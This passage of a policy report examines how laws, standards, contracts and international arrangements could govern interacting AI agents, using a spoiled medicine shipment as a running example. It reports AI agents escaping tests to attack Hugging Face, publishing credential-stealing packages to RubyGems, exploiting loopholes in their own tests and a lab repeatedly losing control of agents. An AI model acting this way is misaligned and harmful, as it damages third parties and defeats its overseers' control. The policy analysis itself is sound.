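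Contracts are probably the most practical way to require safeguards for the medicine shipment. The wholesaler could require every agent to report the packing time and a person to approve any change of route. Nugteren points out that buyers have no standard way to specify such requirements or check that a supplier has met them, and suggests that regulators publish templates. Templates would help small firms most, since large ones can pay lawyers to write their own terms. A small wholesaler might still have to accept whatever terms its logistics company offers.

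Standards bodies rely on others to adopt or enforce their standards. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, could publish an excellent format for agent IDs that nobody adopts. The European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have more influence than most, because a company that follows their official standards under the EU's AI Act is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal duties. Nugteren wants those standards to cover agent IDs and shared logging once pilot projects have shown what works.

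### What the EU AI Act requires of agents

The AI Act is binding and is the most comprehensive AI law in force, but it has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, that an agent normally counts as an AI system and contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary at this stage".

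The EU's AI Act already bans certain kinds of manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required agents that deal with people to disclose that they are AI, and the Commission's AI Office and national authorities have been enforcing the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to start on the same day in August, but the EU has delayed them. It published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports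 that the law also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The Act addresses interaction mostly one company at a time. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor how their systems interact with other AI systems, but each provider can see only its own side, and the Act gives them no way to combine their findings. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further. It lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should evaluate, and calls for techniques that make "ecosystems" of agents safer. Signing the code is voluntary, however, and Nugteren notes that testing one model for a tendency to collude can't detect behaviour that exists only when models interact.

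In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines that would treat linked agents as a single system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A hospital that used three agents to decide which emergency patients to treat first could not avoid the rules by calling each one a minor component. The guidelines would not cover the medicine shipment, because its three agents belong to different firms and booking freight isn't on the high-risk list.

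All three firms could still fall within the Act's territorial scope. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for agent developers, the rules can apply to a company outside Europe when someone in the EU uses its system's output. But a firm within scope may still have few duties, depending on its system's category. Some researchers therefore want any sufficiently autonomous agent to count as high-risk automatically. Nugteren is sympathetic but would also consider which tools the agent has and whether it can act long after anyone instructed it. That seems better than a test of autonomy alone, which would treat an agent that searches the web unattended for hours the same as one that can empty a bank account.

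Enforcement capacity is also limited. In August, the AI Office gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office's first test concerns the recent incidents at AI companies. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament, three civil society groups urge the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare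 about themselves, which would be hard for a unit of 36 people.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Singapore has issued non-binding guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with case studies on multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Nugteren cites the framework's warning that one agent's mistake can quickly cascade to others. The government calls the framework a "living document" in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and is preparing separate guidelines for testing agents.

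The framework's advice would suit the manufacturer in Singapore, which deals with two agents it doesn't control. But the manufacturer could ignore the advice without breaking any law, and the IMDA has no authority over either of its partners.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on standards for agents. NIST's standards are voluntary for American companies unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite a NIST finding about single agents, which used flexible tools to exploit loopholes in their tests. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued advisory guidance on agents in 2026. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, but they cover content that services produce for the public rather than agents that trade with each other.

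Advisory documents can still matter after an accident. If the wholesaler sues the logistics company for negligence, the court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and official guidance is useful evidence of that. A company that ignored the guidance would need to explain why.

### What counts as an incident

A duty to report incidents needs a definition of an incident, and lawmakers have had trouble writing one. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, it isn't clear that the company had to.

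The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents". Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly fit the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

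The Act may also apply only to models on the EU market. Most of the attacking agents used OpenAI's research model, which was never on sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI thinks Sol's part in the attack probably brought the whole incident within the Act. If every agent had run on the research model, OpenAI might not have had to report anything.

In an earlier case, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the rules may be part of the reason. It recommends clearer definitions and, possibly, protection from penalties for companies that report, as in aviation.

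California's law, SB 53, has a higher threshold. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require that physical harm has already happened, and one of those requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes a test and attacks another company often falls outside all four. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although smaller models are likely to overtake today's best as training becomes more efficient. The governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition. LawAI proposes making an attack by an escaped agent reportable as soon as it happens, whether or not it causes harm.

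None of these duties would require a full account of how the medicine spoiled. Nugteren points out that even if the agents were high-risk and the EU rules were already in force, each provider would report only what it could see in its own logs. The reports could also go to different places, since model developers report to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. The authorities would need to match the reports to find out that the packing time and the route both contributed to the spoilage.

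### Suing under laws that already exist

Liability can apply before any regulator acts. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the most advanced AI will fall largely under tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, until governments do more to regulate it before harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But this works only if somebody can identify the company, and even then its share of the blame may be unclear, as with the medicine shipment.

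California is testing a broader approach. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of these incidents.

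The state relies on two old laws that don't mention AI. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air. The state doesn't have to represent a particular victim, and it can ask for an order to prevent future harm. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

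OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Other labs have had similar incidents, but that is a better argument for suing more companies than for dropping this case. The June alert is good evidence that OpenAI missed warnings. Whether the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is more debatable, but courts often ask only whether a company could have foreseen that kind of harm, not its exact form.

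The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California's courts accepted a similar claim against former makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. In early December 2026 the case was still at its first stage, and the court had not tested any of the allegations.

A win for California would effectively impose safeguards on one developer, and others might adopt them to avoid being sued. It would do less for interactions between different companies' agents. All the agents in this case belonged to OpenAI, so the state can hold OpenAI responsible without working out which agent did what. With the medicine, which agent did what is the main thing in dispute. Fifteen other states have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding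 Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Rules between countries

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, thinks governments should start with existing international law. Its staff make the case in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. A state may not use agents to violate another state's sovereignty. It arguably also has a duty of "due diligence", which means it must take care to prevent agents developed or used on its territory from harming people elsewhere, even if a private company runs them.

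This duty might already apply to a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, which LawAI counts among OpenAI's incidents. Australia could argue that the United States had not taken enough care over what an American company was testing. But it would have trouble pursuing the claim. An agent's acts aren't directly attributable to a state, and states usually answer only for harm they could foresee. No central body enforces the rules, and political divisions often stop the UN Security Council from acting. The Partnership's staff acknowledge these gaps and accept that enforcement would largely depend on national law.

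They also want the UN to appoint a special rapporteur on AI and human rights, and to use its two new AI bodies: the scientific panel that assessed the attack on Hugging Face, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and civil society. Both can help countries agree on what happened and what to do, but neither can order a company to do anything.

More than 300 experts and 90 organisations had called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. In late November, the EU was still trying to revive talks on a global pact. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hoped the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would make a deal easier, and was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A binding treaty therefore looks distant, but narrower arrangements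 are moving faster.

The most concrete of these is between China and the United States. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington on 24 September. The September summit prioritised a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for a follow-on technical dialogue, according to SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). Diplomats had dominated the AI discussions between Xi and President Biden in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 summits also involved trade officials and company executives, and SIPRI's researchers credit this wider participation with making more concrete mechanisms possible. The executives know how the systems work, but they also have a commercial interest in protecting their sales.

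A hotline could be valuable even though it requires nothing of companies. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's public admission. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent those five days suspecting the US government. A call from Washington could have eased that suspicion, but only if Washington knew whose agents they were. The hotline therefore depends on companies being able to trace their agents and being required to tell their government quickly.

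### A common minimum, or many experiments?

The best argument for common rules is that some safeguards don't work without them. If ten countries each design their own agent ID, there are 45 pairs of countries whose systems have to recognise each other. If they share one format, each country has to adopt only that one. Common rules would also make it harder for a company to move its riskiest tests to the country with the weakest law while people elsewhere bear the losses. Even OpenAI has called for global standards on incident reporting, according to LawAI.

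The argument for letting countries experiment is that nobody yet knows which rules are best. If one country requires human approval for every change of route and the rule turns out to be useless, other countries can avoid the mistake, whereas a treaty would spread it everywhere and be hard to amend. Singapore, by contrast, revised its own framework after four months. In the United States, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a federal proposal to override state laws on AI, defending the states' freedom to apply existing laws and try new approaches (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

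Letting countries experiment with different rules is less attractive when the people who would suffer from a failure live somewhere else. Countries also learn little from these experiments if each counts incidents differently. Suppose Singapore records 5 failures among agents in a year and Germany records 50. Singapore's rules might be better, or Germany might also be counting near misses. A small set of common minimum rules, including a shared definition of an incident, would make it possible to tell.

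That minimum could be IDs that every country recognises, records that firms must keep for a fixed period, a contact person at each firm, and one definition of an incident. In the case of the spoiled medicine, investigators would then have the packing time and the route within days. Germany, Singapore and California could still disagree about whether a person should have approved the longer flight and who should pay.
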